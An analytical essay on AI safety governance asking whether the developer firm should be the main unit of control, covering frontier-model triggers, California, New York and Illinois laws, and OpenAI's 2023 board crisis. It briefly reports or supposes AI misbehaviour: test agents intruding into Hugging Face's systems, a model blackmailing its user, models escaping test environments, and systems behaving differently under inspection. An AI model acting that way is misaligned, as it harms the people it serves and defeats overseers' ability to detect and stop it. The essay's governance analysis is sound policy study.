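# Whether the developer firm should be the main unit of control in AI safety governance

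## What it means to make the firm the unit of control

AI safety governance is the body of laws, institutions and company practices that aim to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the developer firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train them and decide whether to use or release them. Rule-makers have to pick a unit of control, the thing their rules target. It can be a model, a use of AI, the supply of computer chips, or the firm.

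Some proposals that focus on the firm would regulate it from outside. The purest version, entity-based regulation, attaches duties to a company because of its characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research. Other proposals would change control of the firm itself, including who sits on the board, what the directors owe the public and who can overrule the chief executive. Critics answer that the firm should not rank as the top problem, since courts, regulators, auditors, investors and suppliers also hold gates, which are powers to stop, delay or set conditions on a step in building, using or releasing an AI system.

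### From training run to release

A frontier model starts with pretraining, in which the developer uses large clusters of chips to adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. In post-training, the developer trains it to act as an assistant, refuse some requests and carry out long tasks, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. During training, engineers save snapshots of the model and test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into computers. Internal deployment usually comes next, when the company's own staff use the model before or without a public release. The last stage is external deployment, to a few partners or to anyone who pays. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the sequence into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to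 move from one to the next.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at hacking, shows how much can happen before a release. During training, the company saw early signs of very strong abilities. It feared that the model might damage its own computer systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review of a model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend, before staff could use it widely. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic decided against general release and announced on 7 April that it would limit the model to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. Outside groups, some of them government bodies, had also tested the model, and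 Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment, but the decision remained Anthropic's. Even the company's safety framework, its published statement of which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them, did not require it to hold the model back.

Anthropic has acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the 24-hour review, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, cites evidence that the launch partners had the model well before 7 April, the date on the system card.

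Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, staff experts draft a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, afterward. The board and the trust must approve a report beforehand only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway.

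Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that this committee also "supposedly" has an effective right to approve releases, including the power to halt them.

The firm can also pause its own training partway through. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It did so because its test agents had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because preliminary evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra,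 might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI itself gathered the evidence about Astra, which no customer had used, and set the length of the pause.

### Four claims about the firm

Someone who holds that AI safety should start with the company may mean any of four things:

- Location: the firm is where the danger arises.
- Knowledge: the firm is the best-informed decision-maker.
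- Address: the firm is the best party on which to place legal duties.
- Priority: control over the firm, through its board, owners and executives, is the most important problem to solve.

People often run these together, and the evidence for one can look like evidence for the rest.

The location claim is most convincing for internal deployment. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. The versions that staff use can also be riskier than the ones customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" variants that comply with any request, and internal systems that can read a company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. But other dangers arise outside the developer. When a bank or hospital lets a model act on its records,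 the hazard depends on contracts, local law and approval chains that the developer may know nothing about. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues from this that the deployer, the organization using someone else's model, should have the final say over such actions.

Wang grants most of the knowledge claim, agreeing that developers know their own testing methods, danger thresholds and early warning signs better than any customer does. It does not follow that they should hold final authority, and Wang distinguishes the two as "provider safety" and "provider sovereignty". Wang works in industry and is defending a particular scheme for recording what AI agents do, but the distinction does not depend on the scheme. A firm can also have the evidence without understanding it. OpenAI was better placed than anybody to notice the problem, yet *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke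 and colleagues, 2026) recounts that its engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the test agents in May 2026 and grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July, about two months later.

The address claim, that legal duties should be placed on the firm, requires much less trust in it. A legislature can place duties on a company it distrusts, simply because that company is the one able to run the tests, report the incident and switch the model off. These duties can bind the company whoever its directors are. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both work through the developer, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit both.

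The priority claim needs the most support because it is a comparison. Its defender has to show that better control over the firm would do more for safety than the same effort directed at regulators, auditors, chip supply or anything else. One can consistently accept the other three claims and reject this one.

### The argument for putting the firm first

Laid out in steps, the case for the priority claim runs like this:

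1. Only a few companies can train a frontier model.
2. Those companies see a new model's dangers before anyone else can.
3. They decide whether to go on training the model, and whether to use it internally, before any outsider is necessarily involved.
4. Some of those decisions are impossible to reverse, or have done their harm by the time outsiders learn of them.
5. Therefore the people who control the company hold the only gate that works in time, and getting that control right comes before everything else.

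Premise 1 holds better for developers at the frontier than for those just behind it. Rosenbacke and colleagues count four laboratories whose leaders responded in September 2026 to a call to slow frontier AI development, and add Microsoft. They note that an agreement among those laboratories would not bind other developers, including those who publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to run.

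The Mythos and Astra episodes support premises 2 and 3, and Kwon and Casper's comparison with other industries makes them clearer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors inside power plants with live access to monitoring data. Drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. By contrast, AI rules mostly apply when a system reaches outside users, so the public learns about internal use only what the company chooses to disclose. Internal use also affects later models, because companies use their best models to build them.

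In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Ferreras (2025) calls corporate governance "the missing piece". She argues that insiders know so much more about AI, and so much sooner, that a state regulating from the outside must choose between heavy-handed rules and rules that industry has captured. Even a good rule would arrive late, in her view, because the regulator must first understand the technology, then find the right instrument, then put it into force. She thinks AI is a poor fit for the car safety model because a car is a settled object with a known use, whereas people developing AI keep revising their decisions about both ends and means, so ethical judgment belongs where they make those decisions.

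Her remedy is to add a second chamber, elected by the firm's workers, alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would jointly choose top management, and the workers' chamber could veto major strategic decisions. This goes further than German codetermination, under which employees in large companies fill half the seats on the supervisory board but the shareholders' side picks the chair, who breaks ties.

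Ferreras quotes an open letter in which AI workers say they "do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient" to overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight. The signatories also complained of a lack of effective government oversight. Ferreras takes their distrust as a reason to give them power inside the company. She implies that the special structures tried so far left investors in charge, which is plausible, but she thereby concedes that corporate governance has a poor record on this problem. She also assumes that employees would use a veto for safety. They have the knowledge to do so, but whether they would veto a profitable release is an empirical question, and she gives no example of it. She still sees a role for the state, and expects firms with a workers' chamber to cooperate better with public authorities.

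### The argument against, and how far it reaches

The reply takes the same form:

1. A developer firm needs things from others: chips, data centres, money, customers and the permission of the state.
2. Some of those others can refuse, set conditions or order a stop.
3. At least some of them can learn of a serious problem while there is still time to act.
4. They do not all share the firm's reasons for going ahead.
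5. Therefore a failure inside the firm need not be final, and control over the firm is one safeguard among several.

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that frontier AI has "no single centre of control". Laboratories can publish who decides what, legislatures can attach questions to defence budgets, pension funds can vote their shares, and hospitals can decline to buy from a supplier that will not say who can stop its system. Political scientists call such an arrangement polycentric, meaning that it has several partly independent centres, each with a means of influence the others lack.

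Anthropic's own policy gives a further reason to doubt the priority claim. Anthropic warns in it that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Even if Anthropic had an ideal board, that board would face the same pressure from other laboratories. Reforming every firm at once would avoid this problem, but it would require a law or an agreement, either of which would be an outside gate.

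The reply is weakest at premise 3. Regulators, courts and pension funds can act only on what they know, and they know little while a firm is training a model or using it internally.

Even if the reply succeeds, most of these outside gates act through the firm. When a court orders a company to withdraw a model, the company's own engineers have to withdraw it. An investor's condition takes effect through the board. An embedded evaluator, an outside tester with access like an employee's, works on the firm's terms and so far can warn but not stop anything. A few gates bypass the developer. A chip maker can decline to ship chips, a data centre owner can cut off the machines, and a customer can refuse to turn the product on.

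The reply may refute the priority claim without refuting the address claim. It may even strengthen the address claim, since someone has to carry out an order and the developer is usually the only party who can. A person could consistently want strict legal duties on OpenAI and care very little how it elects its directors.

The priority claim can still be defended if outside gates depend on the firm's compliance. People who run a firm and want to evade the gates can then conceal, delay or litigate, so it matters again who runs the firm. How much it matters depends on how often firms resist, how long they can keep resisting, and whether anyone can act without their cooperation.

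### What counts as control

Both arguments use "control" loosely. Rosenbacke and colleagues define it more strictly. In their sense, control exists only if particular people or institutions, whom one can name, are really able to notice a serious problem, dispute the decision behind it, and block, halt or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those people and institutions must also be accountable if they fail to use that capacity when they should. Warning, auditing and recommending do not count as control. If a step is irreversible, only the power to prevent or constrain it beforehand counts.

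The definition covers institutional control, meaning whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to stop the system. It does not cover technical control, meaning whether engineers can monitor and halt the system. The authors assume they can, which is a large assumption for models that can break out of test environments. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which may incline them towards records and named signatories. Still, the definition is usefully demanding, because a board, a regulator and a chip supplier can all fail it for different reasons.

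Applied to a real attempt to stop or shape frontier AI, it yields most of the following questions.

1. Who could stop what? The definition calls for identifiable people, and a power over public release is no power over a training run.
2. At which stage could they act? A stop that comes after the damage is not control.
3. What information did they have, and did it reach them through the firm? Detection comes first in the definition, and nobody can challenge a decision they have not heard of.
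4. Did they use the power? Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". If the holder left it unused, it is fair to ask whether anyone had to answer for that.
5. Did it work without the firm's cooperation?

The last question comes from the dispute over outside gates and isn't part of the definition. It distinguishes a gate that could still work if the company's board opposed it from one that works only if the company cooperates.

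### A small model of the ranking problem

An illustrative calculation shows what the ranking depends on. Let *f* be the probability that the firm fails to stop a dangerous step, either because it doesn't notice the danger or because it notices and goes ahead. Let *d* be the share of these failures that outsiders can see, and *c* the probability that they stop a failure they can see. Outsiders then stop a fraction *dc* of the dangerous steps that the firm lets through, so a dangerous step gets past both with probability *f*(1 − *dc*).

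In the table, *f* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.8, so the firm misses one dangerous step in five and outsiders are good at stopping what they see. The table shows the chance that the step gets through when outsiders see little and when they see a lot, and how improving either side changes that chance.

| | Outsiders see little (*d* = 0.1) | Outsiders see a lot (*d* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*f* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8) | 0.184 | 0.072 |
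| Outsiders always stop what they see (*c* = 1) | 0.180 | 0.040 |
| Firm misses half as much (*f* = 0.1) | 0.092 | 0.036 |

Without outsiders, the risk would be 0.2. In the left-hand column, capable outside gates remove only 8 per cent of that risk, and making them perfect barely helps. Halving the firm's own error rate cuts the risk in half, so on these figures the firm should rank first. In the right-hand column, the outside gates remove 64 per cent of the risk, and perfecting them does nearly as much good as halving the firm's errors, so there is little reason left for a strict ranking.

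Moving from the left column to the right, without any improvement in the firm, lowers the risk from 0.184 to 0.072. This lowers the risk more than halving the firm's errors while leaving outsiders uninformed. Outside gates do little where the firm controls what outsiders see. The remedy may be to take away that control by placing a legal duty on the firm, which would leave its board unchanged.

*d* is probably high for a public release, since users, researchers, journalists and competitors all look at the product. It is low for internal deployment. Kwon and Casper found that in January 2026 California's law required developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test data behind them. One federal proposal would let regulators demand code, data and the model itself, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, and they would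 see no sign of a purely internal system.

The formula treats *f*, *d* and *c* as independent, but they are not. A firm that expects an outsider to check may take more care, or less. If a regulator learns of a problem two months late, there may be nothing left to stop, and *c* falls towards zero. Outsiders' chance of finding a problem also depends on whether the firm has noticed it. If the firm notices a problem and goes ahead anyway, a reporting duty or an employee who speaks up can reveal it. If the firm has not noticed, as with OpenAI's stray traffic between May and July, its reports will not include the problem, and outsiders will find it only by looking for themselves.

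## A proposal to regulate large developers instead of models or uses

A law that requires developers to disclose what happens inside their companies must specify which developers it covers. The condition that brings a company or model under a law is called its trigger. For frontier AI, lawmakers have mostly chosen a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for a trigger based on the company's spending instead.

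The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's paper in July 2025. Ball worked on it before he joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. They leave open how strict the rules should be, and think they might disagree about it. They confine the proposal to the most advanced systems, and count five to ten American firms that produce them. They are not trying to change who controls those firms, so they argue only for the address claim.

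### Why training compute is a poor trigger

The proposal's example of regulating models is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Critics expected falling computing costs to push ordinary models past the compute threshold, so a later amendment limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

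Supporters meant the threshold of 10^26 operations as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had shown that models become dangerous at that level. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on rough proxies, but they think this one began to fail almost at once. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It was unclear whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, and the bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched o1 in both subjects.

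These models get much of their ability from inference compute, the computation they perform while answering. They do better on many tasks when they have longer to think, though their training compute stays the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, give a later example in a position paper, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. Researchers used inference compute in a new way to get a small Qwen model to perform on a par with o3-mini at its high setting.

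A lawmaker who keeps training compute anyway must decide what to count. When the first thresholds appeared, pretraining took about 99 per cent of the total. By 2025 observers put the share of post-training at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan list further puzzles:

- Developers use one model to write training data for another. Does the computation behind that data count?
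- A training run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy. Do they count the lost work?
- If a model goes on learning after release, is all of its later use "training"?
- Suppose a model above the line discovers a better design, and the company uses the design to train a successor below the line. Does the successor inherit its parent's status?

A legislature can answer each of these questions, but another state may answer them differently, and a company has a reason to keep its accounts just under the limit. Regulators would then have to audit training practices even to find out whether the law applied.

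Ball and Ramakrishnan reject the obvious alternative of starting duties when a model has a specified dangerous ability, such as being able to deceive its developer. They argue that a firm that takes on duties only by finding something dangerous has a reason not to look. This objection seems to me decisive against any test the company runs on itself. Such abilities may also appear in the middle of training, when they are hardest to measure.

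### Why rules about uses miss dangers from training

A law could instead regulate how people use AI, not the developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that the most worrying faults get into a model during training, and that users can rarely detect these faults and may be the victims of them. If a model might blackmail the office that uses it, a rule addressed to the office makes little sense. Legislators would also have to foresee the dangerous uses of a general-purpose technology.

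They add that use-based rules can burden far more people. Texas legislators seriously considered HB 1709 until mid-March 2025, and legislators in at least a dozen states proposed bills based on the same framework. The Texas bill would have required developers, distributors and users other than small businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar services. It defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

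HB 1709 is an easy example for critics of use-based regulation. Its sponsors were writing a kind of civil rights law, and its faults come largely from a loose definition, which a narrower bill on, for example, AI in power grids could avoid. The objection about training would still apply to a better-drafted bill, however. A power company that limits what a model can access still cannot find out what the developer's reinforcement learning did to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some use-based rules may be worthwhile and object only to making them the main defence against risks from frontier AI.

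### Risks that belong to no single model

Even a perfect test of models would miss some dangers. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign state steals it and trains its own system. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety-critical systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such incidents.

Models can also be dangerous in combination. Dozens of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, though each took little compute to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models: a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Either might pass a safety test alone, but the two could be dangerous together, and only somebody looking at the whole company would notice. The risk of internal deployment also depends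 on more than the model. When a developer uses a model to trade on financial markets, for example, the risk depends on the staff, strategies and other software around it.

In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, reaches a similar position by considering how AI is tested. He wants outsiders to ask less often whether a given model is safe and more often whether its developer will cause a catastrophe. His reasons include security, since safeguards on a model do little good if a thief can take the model and remove them. Whether a thief can do this depends on how fast the company patches its software and whether staff open work accounts on personal phones.

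He calls another reason "the Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. If a developer has strong motives to deceive, an inspector cannot be sure that the system being tested is the one the company uses. More tests of the same system will not help, so the inspector needs staff interviews, internal records and employees who are free to speak up.

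Brundage also thinks companies are easier to track than their products. OpenAI's o3 had different test results at different levels of inference compute, and then appeared inside a product called Deep Research. If OpenAI gave that product far more compute, whether it was still the "same system" would be an arbitrary question, but OpenAI would still have a headquarters and an organization chart. He notes that companies had revised their safety frameworks at most a few times while launching many systems. This is the weakest part of his argument, since a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, or follow it less closely without changing the wording. He would still test systems, but he wants the results to feed into an "organizational safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the company as a whole is keeping its risks within bounds.

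### Banks, drugs and the billion-dollar line

American law already regulates some industries, such as banking, at the level of the firm. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators approve drugs one product at a time, and a drug does not usually become more dangerous because of what the company does after making it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI resembles banking because a developer keeps changing a model after release, attackers keep finding new ways to subvert it, and a flaw in one system can spread to others that the company builds or monitors with it.

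The comparison with bank regulation supports continuous supervision better than it supports any particular threshold for deciding which companies to supervise. Large American banks face extra scrutiny once they hold $250 billion in assets, and a bank's assets roughly track how much damage its failure would do. Research spending measures a company's effort, so regulators would still have to infer how much damage the company could do.

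Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The term means developing or training advanced models on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of abilities comparable to human thought across many tasks. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could change it, count only spending on compute, or combine tests.

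A trigger of this kind also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. A model-based law requires a developer to publish its risk findings when it releases a new model, so lawyers must decide whether a modified or recombined system qualifies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme could instead have the developer report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities found in anything it is training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between. They regard improving public knowledge as perhaps the main purpose of regulation for now. In the small model from the previous section, they want to raise *d*, the share of the firm's failures that outsiders can see. The same trigger could support much heavier duties, up to the licences and continuous inspection that nuclear plants face.

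A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. The paper argues that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Banking law, for instance, treats companies under common control as one. The paper adds that evasion would be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

They have more trouble with the other objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below the threshold. In that case, they think rules for the largest firms would no longer be enough, but would still be necessary because the newest dangers would appear at those firms first. They admit that they have no very good answer for what else to do. Strict controls on who may possess a capable model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement, so they put more hope in making critical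 infrastructure harder to attack.

### DeepSeek, incumbents and paperwork

Three weeks before the Carnegie paper appeared, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised against a similar approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor. They call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". Small organizations can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount. A threshold based on company size could also cover a huge retailer or manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI.

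Much of this does not apply to the Carnegie trigger, which is based on spending on frontier research. Bommasani and colleagues warn against customary measures that ignore how the AI industry works, and this is not one of them. It would exclude the retailer and include a laboratory with few employees and enormous computing bills. DeepSeek remains a problem, because a spending test would miss a developer that gets close to the frontier cheaply. A compute test would probably miss it too, if the developer saved money by using less compute. Bommasani and colleagues accept this and advise against using training compute alone. They would keep it, if at all, as a first filter that is easy to apply.

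They also suggest asking when a company can know that it is covered, how easily the quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can check it. Planned spending does well on timing, since a company knows its budget before it trains anything. Accountants can measure spending, though they would argue about which salaries and servers belong to frontier research. Whether outsiders can check matters most. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and few complied. An auditor can inspect a company's books, and a data centre operator may be able to confirm a training run, but the public can do neither.

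Goemans and colleagues are more supportive of regulating the company. They call entity governance a foundation that other measures should build on. They also think it can address what they call non-model gains, which are improvements that come from inference compute, added software or special data rather than a better underlying model. For instance, a company could require an extra safety review before it lets a model reason for much longer than before. They also name three weaknesses of entity governance.

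Rules for companies are hard to apply to open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run or change, because responsibility is scattered among people the developer has never met. Changing the spending threshold would not solve this. Licences and entry requirements may also protect incumbents. Fortune (2025) reported that when California passed its law, Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies. That risk depends on what the law requires. A licence might keep firms out of the market, but a duty to publish does not, and a high spending threshold exempts startups altogether.

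The remaining weakness is that compliance can become mere paperwork. A company can have a risk committee, a reporting channel and a long policy without any of them changing what it releases. The best remedy is to give someone outside the company enough access to compare the documents with what staff actually do, which Brundage also wants. Without that access, regulators may get more documents under a law about companies than under a law about models, but learn no more from them.

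### What three states enacted

California enacted the first state frontier AI safety law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and by March 2026 an amendment had brought it close to California's text. Illinois became the third state in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

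All three use the same two triggers, training compute and revenue. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained one or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's legislators at first also required compute costs above $100 million but dropped that test to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

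Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering, for example, the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The acts define catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, crime by an unsupervised model or loss of control.

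A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers its tests, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance and internal use of models. Its release reports must summarize its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The states differ on other points, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show.

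| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not in this act | Yes |
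| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A property of a model triggers these laws, and the release and incident reports also cover particular models. The revenue test, the framework, the registration and the audit apply to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a mixture, a model-based trigger with duties about the company's conduct, and thought it could be a sensible intermediate step. New York placed its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which fits their comparison with banks.

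But the company's duties often depend on the 10^26 threshold. The framework and the summaries about internal use need only cover the developer's frontier models. California's whistleblower chapter is wider, protecting safety staff who report a catastrophic risk from any of the developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size. Illinois limits the equivalent protection to frontier models.

The acts count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the compute total, which settles one of the counting questions, but they do not mention synthetic data or crashed runs. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modified model counts as new.

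None of these duties lets an official hold back a dangerous model. The usual sanction is a fine, and a $1 million fine is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Fortune reported that Brundage called California's act a step forward but found the penalties weak. The fines also apply only to large developers. The strongest provision may be the duty to obey one's own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but a company may change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

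Current models can fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

A model below the line is not a "frontier model" in any of the three states. Its developer does not have to publish a release report for it or tell the state about an incident involving it, though California encourages developers to do so. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer because of another model, and it publishes system cards, but it would be doing so by choice for models below the line.

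### Three invented developers

Consider three hypothetical companies. Alder spends $3 billion a year on frontier research, has $2 billion in revenue, and used 6 × 10^25 operations to train its best model. Birch is a small lab that spends $60 million a year, earns $5 million, and has found a method that gets near-frontier results from 2 × 10^25 operations. Cedar, a software company with $2 billion in revenue, downloads an open-weight model that another firm trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and adapts it with 10^23 more.

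| Trigger | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a model above 10^26 operations (the three states) | No | No | Probably not |
| Spends over $1 billion a year on frontier research (Carnegie) | Yes | No | No |
| Meets both tests | No | No | No |
| Meets either test | Yes | No | Probably not |

Alder has no duties under the state laws, despite its size. It could train ten such models, using 6 × 10^26 operations in all, and run them together without any one model exceeding the 10^26 threshold. The laws would apply if it used more than 4 × 10^25 operations of further reinforcement learning on its best model, or began a training run that it intended to take past 10^26. A startup that spent $150 million on one model at 1.1 × 10^26 would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. The Carnegie trigger would cover Alder but not the startup.

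Birch meets none of the tests in the table. Lowering the compute line to 10^25, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, would catch it, along with many models that nobody worries about. If Birch scaled its method up to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the states would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have to file the basic reports but would face no fines for failing to do so. To cover Birch as it stands, a law would have to be based on what its model can do or how many people depend on it. Bommasani and colleagues find both approaches promising, but doubt that enough trustworthy tests exist yet. Someone other than Birch would also have to run the tests, because leaving them to Birch would bring back the incentive not to look.

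Whether Cedar is covered depends on how each law is worded. The computing total for its adapted model exceeds 10^26 operations because it includes the original training run. However, California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and Cedar itself used only 10^23 operations, about one three-thousandth of the total. Illinois omits those words and refers to training a frontier model with computing power that meets the definition, so a lawyer has slightly more room to argue that Cedar qualifies. The Carnegie test would not cover Cedar unless it began spending like a frontier laboratory. If Cedar's engineers removed the model's safeguards while adapting it, the company that trained the original could not restore them, even if it had met every duty in all three states.

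## OpenAI's board and the state attorneys general who set conditions on it

None of these triggers affects who runs a company. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, people have fought openly over who is in charge. Its directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back. Two state attorneys general then set terms for the company's restructuring, and a co-founder tried to undo the result in court.

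### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations could not pay for frontier models. They set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment (Frazier 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

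The nonprofit's directors had more formal power than most boards. No shareholder could vote them out, and a majority of them could remove the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

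The people who reversed the decision had no legal right to do so. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors stepped down. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it supplied the data centres OpenAI used. It also made the employees' threat believable by offering jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Other investors pressed for Altman's return and could refuse to put in more money. The directors could have kept their seats, but the company might have lost nearly all its staff.

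The argument for outside gates starts from a developer's dependence on others for resources such as money and computing power. In November 2023, people OpenAI depended on used that leverage to get its chief executive reinstated. People with leverage over a firm can push it away from caution as well as towards it, especially if they have a financial stake in its growth. The episode doesn't support ranking control of the firm first either, because the directors had that control in law and lost it less than a week after using it.

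It is less clear that the directors were trying to make AI safer. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and it found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had caused the chief executive's dismissal. But at a trial in 2026, former directors testified that they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes, Courthouse News reported, and one of them, Helen Toner, called the original mission "deeply related" to safety. Both accounts may be true, since a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it cannot supervise his safety decisions. Still, nobody has shown that the directors were trying to stop a particular model. They were trying to remove a popular chief executive, which is probably harder than delaying a release.

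### Why two states had a say

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business and become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

A charity receives tax exemption and donations for a stated purpose, and its assets stay committed to that purpose. Its beneficiaries can rarely enforce this commitment themselves, so a state official does it for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets under a state law that also covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California.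 That law is the basis for the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI.

Frazier compares OpenAI's mission to a contract with the two states. He notes that courts in both states can consider evidence from outside the founding documents, so OpenAI's public statements had legal weight, including one from 2023 that it did not need to be the first to develop AGI.

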